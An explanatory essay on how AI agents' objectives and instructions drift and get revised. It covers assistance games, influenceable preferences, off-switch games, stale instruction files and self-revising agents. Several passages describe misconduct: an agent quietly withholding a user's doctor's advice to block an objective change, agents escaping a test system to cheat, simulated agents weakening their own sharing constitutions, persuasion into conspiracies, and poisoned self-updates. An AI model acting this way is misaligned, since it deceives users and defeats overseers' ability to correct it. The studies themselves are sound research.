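Under Lehman's first law, people must keep adapting an E-type system, but the law doesn't specify which part. A company can rewrite the rules for its models many times and still want the same thing from them. An agent's objective can stay the same through many such revisions if it refers to whatever people want instead of a particular result. This only partly settles the question if the agent can change what people want, because somebody must then decide which of their wants count.

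### Four things that people can revise

The translator's agent, which handles her email and purchases, has at least four levels that someone could revise.

| Level | Example | What happens | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The steps for buying a ticket | The railway redesigns its website | The agent fills in the new form |
| Task instruction | "Book me a train to Leeds on Wednesday" | The client moves the meeting | She asks for Thursday |
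| Standing rule | "Ask me before spending more than £50" | Fares rise, and the agent asks about nearly every trip | She raises the limit to £80 |
| Objective | Do what she would want, within the law | All of the above | None |

The agent's objective stays the same because it refers to whatever the traveler currently wants, just as a standing order for "today's newspaper" doesn't have to be rewritten each morning. If the objective had been to minimize her travel costs, someone would have had to replace it once she cared more about getting home early.

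The levels are harder to keep apart in practice. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a set of principles for keeping agents in line with their users, gives the example of a traveller whose company payment account has stopped working. The traveller tells the agent to charge a personal card just this once. If the agent proposes the card again and the traveller keeps accepting it for convenience, a task instruction has become a standing rule that nobody decided on, and the traveller keeps lending the company money. Long and Chilton suggest that the agent ask whether to switch back when the company account is available again.

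### An agent that does not know what its user wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-developed case for a fixed objective. It gives a robot one objective, which is to maximise reward for the human, and the robot has to learn what the human finds rewarding. An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers people's goals from their behaviour. An engineer could then give the robot those same goals, but a robot that copied the goals of someone who wants coffee every morning would want coffee itself instead of bringing that person some.

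They describe this as a game, now usually called an *assistance game*, between a human H and a robot R:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of preferences the human might have. The human knows the actual one, θ, and the robot doesn't.
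- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for one step, which measures how well that step suits a human with preference θ. Both players receive it.
- P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and preference, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The robot acts to maximise the expected total of these rewards. Both players receive the same reward, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one of the best joint plans depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each possible preference.

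In the example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. If θ is the weight the human puts on paperclips, then p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human first makes two items, and the robot can then make 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind. The robot starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its average θ is 1/2. Making 50 of each is worth 50, while making 90 of either kind has an expected worth of 45, so without further evidence the robot should make 50 of each.

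Now suppose the human makes two staples, and the robot knows that the human does this only when θ is below 1/3. Its average estimate of θ drops to 1/6. Ninety staples are now worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, while 50 of each are still worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. The evidence has changed its belief and action, but it is still maximising the same reward.

The human may also act differently because the robot is watching. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, so two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1. But if the robot assumes that people always take their best immediate option, it will infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It will then make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot will make 50 of each, which are worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. Designers who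 treat every choice as a plain record of what someone likes will misread people who have learned to use their choices to signal their preferences to the robot.

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier games had around ten or fewer possible values for the human's preferences and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Its method handles an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for repeated assistance that, in the long run, achieve at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best joint plan's reward. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and computer scientists believe they are different. So even if "serve the human" is the right objective, an agent may fall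 well short of it.

### Which preferences count if the agent can change them?

In the 2016 framework, θ is static by definition. If the translator's preferences change anyway, her agent may be slow to notice. Suppose it assumes that she picks a quiet hotel over a central one with some fixed probability, and at first treats every probability as equally likely. After 98 quiet hotels in a row, it estimates a 99% chance of another. Then she injures her knee and wants to stay near the station. If she never explains this, she must choose 98 central hotels in a row before the estimate falls to 50%. An engineer can narrow this model gap by giving recent choices more weight, without changing the objective.

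Preferences that change because of the agent are a harder problem, and a different one from performative prediction, in which a predictor changes its own data. Here the agent changes the standard by which people judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the usual mathematics so that the agent's action affects the person's next preference as well as the next state of the world:

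T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him some, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. Natural Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and converted Bob rates it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0 to natural Bob, the scores over ten steps are as follows.

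| Preferences that count | Show conspiracies every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

Every row is a way of satisfying Bob's preferences, but leaving him alone is better under the first and converting him is better under the other two. An engineer who writes "satisfy the user's preferences" into an agent therefore leaves a requirement gap.

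If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system that used his initial preferences would keep him one, and would pull him back if he ever lost interest. Using those preferences is therefore less safe than it looks. Carroll and colleagues borrow another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek has the ambition, above all others, to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become one. He hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores his life by the old ambition.

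We can't tell from the numbers which row is right. A child who hates the first violin lesson and loves the next nine could produce the same scores as Bob, and many parents would approve of those lessons. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that the influence can seem desirable when the same mathematics is paired with a different story.

They compared eight such objectives and found a fault in each. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble the second row. Training a chatbot on people's ratings resembles the third, and can reward flattery because raters judge an answer after reading it. Limiting how far ahead a system plans removes some of the incentive, because converting Bob earns no reward until the third step. But clickbait earns its reward at the first step, and only a system that plans further ahead will take account of the readers that clickbait later drives away.

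Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive standard exists for helping people whose preferences change. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. For an agent's designers, though, that choice is part of the objective, so someone has to make it and could later conclude that it was wrong.

### How much do AI systems change their users?

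Bob is invented, but AI systems can both spread and reduce belief in conspiracies. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower average belief. Compared with people it had argued out of the theory, people it had argued into believing it rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more, so a system that learned from those ratings would have been learning to mislead.

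A later correction reversed the effect, however, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them.

AI systems are also better at open persuasion than people who do it for a living. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive mainly because they could supply more information faster, and they were nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for charity. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

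In most such experiments, researchers assign people to a conversation in which the AI openly argues a case. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the same unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

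The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also found no evidence that the persuasive power seen in studies has carried over into real politics.

This is evidence against a chatbot being able to covertly change its users' politics in two months, but it is weaker evidence about agents. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, while an agent that books hotels chooses which ones its user sees. The experiment on search results found that order alone strongly affects what people click. People's taste in hotels may also be easier to change than their politics. None of these experiments measured whether using an agent for months changes what people want from their travel, work or friends.

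A large effect isn't necessarily bad, either. If 21 out of 100 people change their minds after hearing good arguments that they knew were meant to persuade them, they may be glad they listened. Carroll and colleagues' θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so the same change in θ could represent learning a fact or being tricked.

### Leaving gaps for later judgement

Economists and lawyers have long dealt with people who act on someone else's behalf under instructions that can't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI. A complete contract would fix the agent's pay for every action in every possible situation, and usually nobody can write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop.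 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI designers should expect the rewards they specify to be incomplete too.

Parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, perhaps because they plan to renegotiate once they know more or expect a court to settle what they left out. The translator could likewise wait until a client pays late before deciding how her agent should treat such clients. When she then tells it to send two polite reminders, she is filling a gap she knew about, and it seems odd to call this a new objective. On this view, deciding who may fill the gaps matters more than whether the original wording was right.

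An objective can even work better if it leaves out something easy to specify. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, which it can't measure. If the translator scored her agent on how fast it answered emails, she might get quick, careless replies.

People fill many gaps without asking anyone. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and then meets a vase in its path. If its reward covers only boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention the vase will still walk around it, because law and custom add a term about not breaking the customer's things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to consult these outside norms. They think that building in one community's norms would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right action varies so much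 with the situation and people's beliefs. For example, the vase wouldn't matter if the boxes held equipment for injured patients, unless the patients believed that breaking it would anger the gods.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds similar gaps in an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't say which methods are acceptable or when the agent must report back. Agency law addresses such gaps for human agents, but Kolt warns that the usual remedies, such as monitoring and penalties, may not work on systems that act at superhuman speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. A court can settle a contract's meaning a year after the fact, but by then an AI agent could have acted on its own reading of the gap many thousands of times.

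### Fixing some constraints and letting goals change

Designers could also keep a few limits fixed and leave everything else open to revision. The translator's agent might pursue whatever she currently wants, but it would never pay anyone she hasn't approved and would always stop when she tells it to. OpenAI did something similar when it reorganised its whole Model Spec in October 2026 and kept its red lines.

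Carroll and colleagues tested two broad constraints of this kind. One forbids the agent from changing how a person's preferences would have developed without it. The other permits influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the agent had done nothing. In Bob's case, both constraints allow the agent only to do nothing. The same happens in many of their other examples, so constraints broad enough to rule out all bad influence may also rule out a tutor or a therapist.

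The rule about approved payees is narrow enough to leave the agent useful, but it depends on assumptions about the world. A fraudster who takes over an approved supplier's email account can send new bank details, and the agent may treat the supplier as the same payee. The translator would then have to reword the rule, even though its purpose hasn't changed.

Who may reword the objective also matters. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) simulated farms run by AI agents that grew hops or barley and traded to make beer. Each agent had a short written constitution, which in the simplest version required it to return at least half of its beer to humans. It could invest the rest in taking over other farms. After each round, the agent revised its constitution in light of the results. Over repeated revisions aimed at better performance, agents weakened the sharing rule, merged it with growth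 goals or replaced it with practical tips. Farms that shared less also expanded faster, and those that followed the simple sharing rule soon disappeared.

Sharing lasted longer when the agents also refused to trade with those that kept too much, though it eventually collapsed. It lasted longest when they shared and enforced the rule only while they were in a large majority. Chassang built the conflict between sharing and growth into the game, so the results don't show how often real agents would face it. The results give a reason not to let agents edit their own constraints, but they give less support to constraints without exceptions, since the agents that enforced sharing at all times were at a disadvantage once they were in the minority.

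### Will an agent accept a new objective?

All these proposals assume that the agent lets people make the change. Suppose the translator's agent aims to maximise her income, and after an illness she wants to replace this objective with one that also limits her hours. The agent predicts that she will earn £60,000 next year under the old objective and £35,000 under the new one. Allowing the change would cost £25,000 of income, so an agent that always picks the action with the highest score on its present objective has a reason to prevent the change, even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

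It could do so quietly, for instance by leaving her doctor's advice out of its summary of her email. Soares and colleagues examined this problem in 2015 and, according to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, were not optimistic about designing powerful systems that would neither resist nor manipulate such changes.

The argument applies only to agents that plan around changes to their own objective and have some means of interfering with those changes. The agents that escaped from a closed test system in July 2026 had some of those means, but they were trying to cheat on a test, so their escape isn't evidence that they would resist a new objective.

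One proposed answer is to compensate the agent. If the translator's agent gets a credit of £25,000 when she changes its objective, both options score £60,000 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) cites an earlier finding that designers can at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. If the credit is even £1,000 too small, the agent gains by blocking the change, and if it is that much too large, the agent gains by provoking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the credit to buying someone out of a contract, and warn that the agent might act beforehand to increase the amount.

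The second answer is also based on uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let the human decide. Suppose the translator's agent is considering a rush job for her. It estimates a 60% chance that the job would be worth £60 to her and a 40% chance that, because she is tired, it would do £40 worth of harm.

- Accepting the job is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = £20 on average.
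- Switching itself off is worth nothing.
- Asking her is worth 0.6 × 60 = £36, because she will turn down the job if it would do harm.

If she never decides wrongly, the agent does best by leaving the decision to her, and accepting her correction serves its objective. If she decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking her is worth £(36 − 52e), which falls below £20 once e exceeds about 31%.

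The advantage of asking also shrinks as the agent learns. If it becomes 95% sure that she would benefit, accepting the job is worth £55 and asking is worth 57 − 59e, so asking is worse if her error rate is above 3.4%. An agent that was certain would do better to ignore her if she made any errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a more general version. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables the switch, but if the human sometimes errs, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The proof covers a single exchange and assumes that the human and robot start with the same beliefs, which is unlikely in practice, according to the paper.

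Drift in the translator's preferences makes this worse. An agent that has learned her old preferences very well, and assumes they are fixed, may treat her first refusals after she changes her mind as mistakes. To stay correctable over several years, it would have to remain uncertain whether she still wants what she used to.

Even then, uncertainty makes the agent open to correction only about the things it is uncertain of. An agent built to satisfy whatever preferences Bob has at each moment could know nothing about his tastes and accept every hint about them. If its designers later decided that it should have respected the preferences he started with, they would be changing its scoring rule. That change would lower its score by 800 points under the present rule, so it would have the same reason to resist as the agent that maximised the translator's income.

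## How can a deployed agent's specification be kept up to date?

Even if an agent accepts every correction, its owner still has to notice when its specification is out of date and decide what to change. Lehman and Ramil made some fifty recommendations for planning and managing changes to ordinary software, including that developers record their assumptions, estimate how likely each one is to change, review them on a schedule and after relevant events, and alternate between adding functions and cleaning up. Most of the evidence on whether such advice suits AI agents comes from the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents.

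### Recording assumptions and reasons

Suppose an online kitchenware shop uses an agent to read complaints and pay refunds. A record of the assumptions behind the agent's instructions could have three lines.

| Assumption | Instruction that depends on it | Chance of change | When to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every order costs less than £100 | Pay refunds without asking a person | High | Monthly, and when the shop adds a product line |
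| A courier's scan means that the goods have come back | Pay as soon as the scan arrives | Medium | Every three months, and after a disputed refund |
| Customers have 14 days to cancel an online order | Refuse later requests | Low | Yearly, and when consumer law changes |

If the shop starts selling sofas, someone can use the record to look up which instructions depend on the price of an order. Without it, they would have to reread every instruction and guess what its writer had assumed. The record covers only assumptions that somebody thought of. Partly for this reason, Lehman and Ramil recommended that one group build a system and another validate it, since the second group is more likely to question what the first took for granted.

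Instructions seem to be hard to maintain when people forget the reasons for them. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in files from 1,867 software projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its history, and people became less likely to delete an instruction as it got older. Chakrabarti's explanation is that they no longer knew why it was there. Testing whether a file still needs an instruction is difficult because two instructions may do the same job, so that removing either one does no harm but removing both does. To be sure, someone would have to test every combination, and the median file, with 39 instructions, has 2³⁹, or about 550 billion. Someone who knows why a colleague added an instruction only has to check whether that reason still holds.

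Chakrabarti also treats the falling deletion rate as evidence against drift, since people should delete old instructions more often if those are the ones that go out of date. But people can delete an outdated instruction only if they notice that it is outdated, so the instructions they left in place may still be wrong.

Chakrabarti tested whether recording the reasons for instructions helps by having AI models maintain a prompt over 51 rounds. The models had to work out a hidden set of requirements from vague reports of failures. Some could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that led to it, the suspected cause and what happened afterwards. Without comments, the prompts ended up 211% larger than a reference prompt, compared with only 1% larger with comments. But both kinds met only 44% of the requirements, while the reference prompt met about 86%. The hidden requirements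 also never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether such records help people find instructions that have become false because the world changed.

### How much to add at once

Lehman and Ramil also gave a rule for the size of a release. Let m be the average growth over the last five or so releases and s the standard deviation, which measures how widely the growth varied. If the last five releases added 40, 50, 45, 55 and 60 modules, m is 50. The squared differences from 50 are 100, 0, 25, 25 and 100, which total 250, so s = √(250/4), or about 7.9, and m + 2s is about 66.

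| Planned growth | Rating | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 modules (m) | Safe | Go ahead |
| Between 50 and 66 | Risky | Expect delays or faults, and plan a clean-up release afterwards |
| Close to 66 (m + 2s) or more | Very risky | Spread the work over several releases, or clean up first |

Engineers use similar thresholds to detect when a manufacturing process has left its usual range. If growth varied randomly and followed a bell curve, only about 2% of releases would exceed m + 2s.

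The rule depends on the steady trends that Lehman's third and fifth laws describe, and many open-source projects don't show those trends. The rule also lets a team raise its own limit. If the next release adds 66 modules, the average of the latest five rises to about 55 and the upper limit to about 72, even though the system may be no easier to change.

The rule is untested for agent instructions, and it isn't obvious what to count. A single sentence, such as "trust customers who say a parcel is lost", could affect more refunds than fifty sentences about tone.

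Chakrabarti found that about two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in mass rewrites, each of which removed at least three-quarters of a file. In 52 files, the median rewrite cut the number of instructions by 73%. After these rewrites, the files grew by 4.8% with each set of changes, compared with 2.8% before.

A small test on 11 cases from real projects suggests one reason why files grow back. An agent met 42.1% of the requirements on test tasks with the original files, but only 37.5% with the developers' own rewrites, which had cut the average file from 111 instructions to 27. When an AI model pruned the original files using reconstructed reasons for the instructions, it removed only about 19 instructions per file, and the agent met 44.2% of the requirements. A model that pruned without reasons removed even fewer, and the agent met 37.6%. Regular clean-up may therefore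 do harm if the people or models doing it don't know what each instruction is for.

### Repairing the refund agent

Suppose the shop starts selling sofas and nobody reviews the record of assumptions. A customer asks to return a £1,400 sofa but posts back only a cushion, and the agent pays the full £1,400 when the courier scans the parcel. Krentsel and colleagues propose a five-step response to such failures, which they call the assurance-revision loop. The shop could apply it as follows:

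1. Preserve the evidence. The shop saves the customer's messages, the scan, the agent's instructions and the versions of the software involved, so that engineers can reproduce the payment.
2. Find what failed. The agent did what its instructions told it to do. But nobody had written down that a person should approve large refunds, which is a requirement gap, and a scan no longer meant that the goods had come back, which is a model gap.
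3. Revise whatever failed. The owner requires a person's approval for refunds above £100, and warehouse staff must confirm what is in each parcel.
4. Rerun the checks. Engineers test the sofa case along with a few hundred ordinary refunds, in case the agent now refuses those.
5. Release gradually. The new version first handles old complaints, then live ones without paying anybody, then 1% of customers. The shop decides beforehand when to stop, for example if refunds exceed £2,000 in a day, and makes sure it can restore the old version.

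The second step largely determines whether the repair lasts. If the engineers had only told the agent never to refund a sofa, it could make the same mistake with a wardrobe.

Restoring old instructions can't undo what an agent has already done. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes statistical tests for updates, acknowledges this limit. Krentsel and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent take only reversible actions when nobody is available to settle an open question. The refund agent could arrange to collect the sofa and wait until Monday to make the payment.

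Krentsel and colleagues also recommend that an agent ask for guidance when it meets an unfamiliar case. For example, an agent that has paid thousands of refunds below $100 should ask before paying its first four-figure refund. This rule would have stopped the sofa refund even if nobody at the shop had thought about sofas, but it wouldn't stop a fraudulent £90 refund that looked like all the others. They drew the steps from long-established practice in safety and security engineering but did not measure how many failures the loop prevents.

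### Why more automated reviewers may not help

Having three more agents review each refund would not stop the refund for the sofa, because all three would read the same instruction to pay as soon as the scan arrives. If each agent missed a tenth of the bad refunds, independently of the others, all three would miss only one in a thousand, but a mistake in the instruction misleads all of them at once. Using models from three different companies would not change this, so somebody has to open the parcel to catch the mistake.

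Krentsel and colleagues argue that extra reviewers of any kind can catch ordinary errors, but that if they work from the same requirements, environment description and tests, they add no evidence that any of these is right.

Somebody must also decide what the shop wants. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who use written specifications to direct coding agents. Suppose a specification requires a website to log users out after 30 minutes, but the code waits for 60. Somebody should correct the code if the agent made a mistake, or the specification if the owners later decided on 60 minutes. An automated check can detect the mismatch but can't determine which is wrong.

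For this reason, Krentsel and colleagues expect human judgement to become the scarcest resource. Only a few people are entitled to decide a company's goals, and the company can't buy more of their hours the way it can buy more computing power or better models. Those people already struggle to keep up. One practitioner interviewed by Agarwal and colleagues said "I'm not reading it" about the output of an agent that changes a thousand lines at once.

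Agents can take over some of the work, such as sorting logs. One tool condenses thousands of records of agents' work into 14 types of failure. But staff who see only the rare, difficult refunds will get little practice at judging refunds and may become worse at it.

### Fixed parts inside a changing whole

Formal specifications remain useful for the parts of the job that stay the same. If a customer paid p for an order and the refunds on it are r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, the shop's payment software could enforce

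r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ p

Software that blocks a second refund for the same item is an S-type component in Lehman's sense, because a fixed specification defines what counts as correct. Engineers can prove that it always enforces the rule, whatever the agent decides and however often the owner rewrites the agent's instructions. The rule would prevent the agent from refunding a sofa twice, but not from refunding it once when the customer has returned only a cushion.

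In *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy*, Eisele recommends keeping lasting rules in forms that software can check, such as database constraints, access policies and tests. Developers would discard most of the written plan for a change once the change is live. A check that fails can hold up the next release, whereas a false paragraph in an old document may go unnoticed for years.

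*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) applies a similar idea to the specifications themselves. It describes a program that checks, at every change, whether each part of the code uses only the parts listed in its specification, and blocks the change if not. The check uses no AI model, so it gives the same result every time.

Many projects could benefit from such a check. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) examined 184 rules in instruction files about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all of those stayed broken. Drift can't explain these mismatches, because they were there from the start. Ghimire and Damian suggest that the rules often describe the structure a team wants its program to have. An automatic check would have exposed the mismatches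 at once, but the team would still have had to decide whether to change the rules or the code.

### Agents that revise themselves

Because people have so little time, they could let an agent update its own specification. The prototype that Robol and Giorgini built could revise its goals, how it interpreted its environment, and which actions it could take. They don't describe any step where a person approved a change.

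If the refund agent tried many versions of its rules without such a step and kept those that ended complaints fastest, it would probably end up refunding everyone.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves a more general version of this in a mathematical model of evolution. In each generation, an agent creates n variants of its behaviour, keeps the one that an evaluator rates highest and learns from there. More variants always make it adapt faster. In the most favourable case, the gain grows roughly as 2 log n, so going from 10 variants to 100 doubles the gain. But if the evaluator has the wrong target, extra variants only bring the agent to that target sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Real outcomes may eventually correct the error, as when the shop runs out of money, but this can take a long time.

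Other designers let an agent propose changes but not approve them. In *EvoAgent* (2026), an agent can suggest changes to its skills (stored procedures) but can't edit the skills directly, and the method for generating improvements stays fixed. *ETA* (2026), a system for agents that perform physical tasks, doesn't let the agent rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules. A program tests each proposed update before it can take effect.

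*AskALCF* (2026) describes a support agent for users of high-performance computers. Human reviewers must approve every change that reaches those users. A change also has to improve the cases it was meant to fix while leaving a set of control cases stable. An agent's answers vary from run to run, so without controls a change could look like an improvement by luck.

These precautions are sensible, but there is little evidence on how well they work over time. The experiments with EvoAgent, for instance, used a fixed set of questions and didn't measure how the agent performed as changes accumulated.

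A harmful update may also pass tests of this kind. Suppose the refund agent finds that customers who quote the code VIP7 are always satisfied when it pays them without waiting for a return. It proposes making this a rule. The code might belong to a real promotion, or one fraudster might have sent all the messages. The satisfaction scores would be the same in both cases, so a reviewer has to find out where the evidence came from. The reviewer should also test the rule on cases that the agent didn't use to develop it, which *Evidence-Governed Adoption* emphasises.

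*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which an attacker supplied 3 of the 30 records an agent learned from. All 25 corrupted updates got through without a check, but a preliminary check that required evidence from varied sources blocked all of them.

A fraudster with several accounts might still get past such a check. The check could also block correct updates, because important news often has a single source. If the shop's owner announces a real promotion in one email, the reviewer has to confirm that the owner sent it, and more evidence from customers wouldn't help. Bad updates can also happen without an attacker. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) points out that a self-revising agent can introduce new vulnerabilities by itself.

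### What upkeep costs

Adding instructions makes the existing ones harder to follow. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that as the number of instructions rose from two to ten, the average conflict between pairs of them increased and models followed a smaller share of the instructions. For example, limits on word count, sentence count and words per sentence may each be easy to meet alone but hard to meet together.

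An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of cases. The shop's owner should therefore replace "pay refunds without asking a person" when adding the £100 limit. If the old line stays at the top and the limit is added at the bottom, the agent may keep paying refunds over £100 without asking.

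The best evidence of how much extra work an outdated instruction causes comes from coding agents. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents fixed bugs when each of three real outdated instructions was left alone, corrected or deleted. One was a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but it often appeared to succeed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about two more steps per run with the outdated command than with the corrected one, an increase of a third. Deleting the command saved no steps, because the agent then had to work out how to run the tests. The study found no measurable extra work from the other two instructions.

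The agents fixed the bug in nearly all of the 732 runs, so anyone who looked only at the success rate would have missed the problem. No agent corrected the instruction file, so later sessions would run into the same problem.

An outdated instruction can also lead an agent to break working code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those 20.

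Xu and Wu then told the agents, in one added sentence, to follow the existing code where it conflicted with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4% to 91%, and the agents reported the conflicts they found in every run. But in all 40 projects, Xu and Wu had made the documentation outdated, not the code. If the code is wrong instead, as when an agent mistakenly sets the website's limit to 60 minutes, the next agent to follow the same instruction will copy the mistake. Asking for a report is therefore safer than telling agents to follow the code, because a person can then decide whether to correct the code or the documentation.

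Few of these statements are wrong, but many projects contain at least one error. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where files or folders are, around 12 per project, and estimate that 2.2% were wrong. If errors were independent, 1 − 0.978¹², or about 23%, of projects would have at least one. According to Mehtiyev and colleagues, *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) flagged possibly outdated references in 23.0% of 356 projects. That study looked for names of pieces of code, so the close match is partly a coincidence. When developers moved code and made a statement about its location false, they fixed the statement 61% of the time, mostly in the same set of changes.

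Writing specifications in the first place also takes time. One team that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that working from specifications used two to three times as much text as prompting the agent directly, and took about twice as long. After months, the team could not prove that its code had improved.

How much upkeep a specification needs depends largely on how detailed it is. About 78% of the specifications that Agarwal and colleagues judged included details of how to build the software, and three-quarters of those named particular functions, classes or library versions. Such details can go out of date when a programmer reorganises the code, even if people still want it to do the same thing. If a business changed its payment company, for example, it would have to rewrite the instruction "call version 3 of the payment company's refund function", but could keep "a person approves refunds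 above £100".
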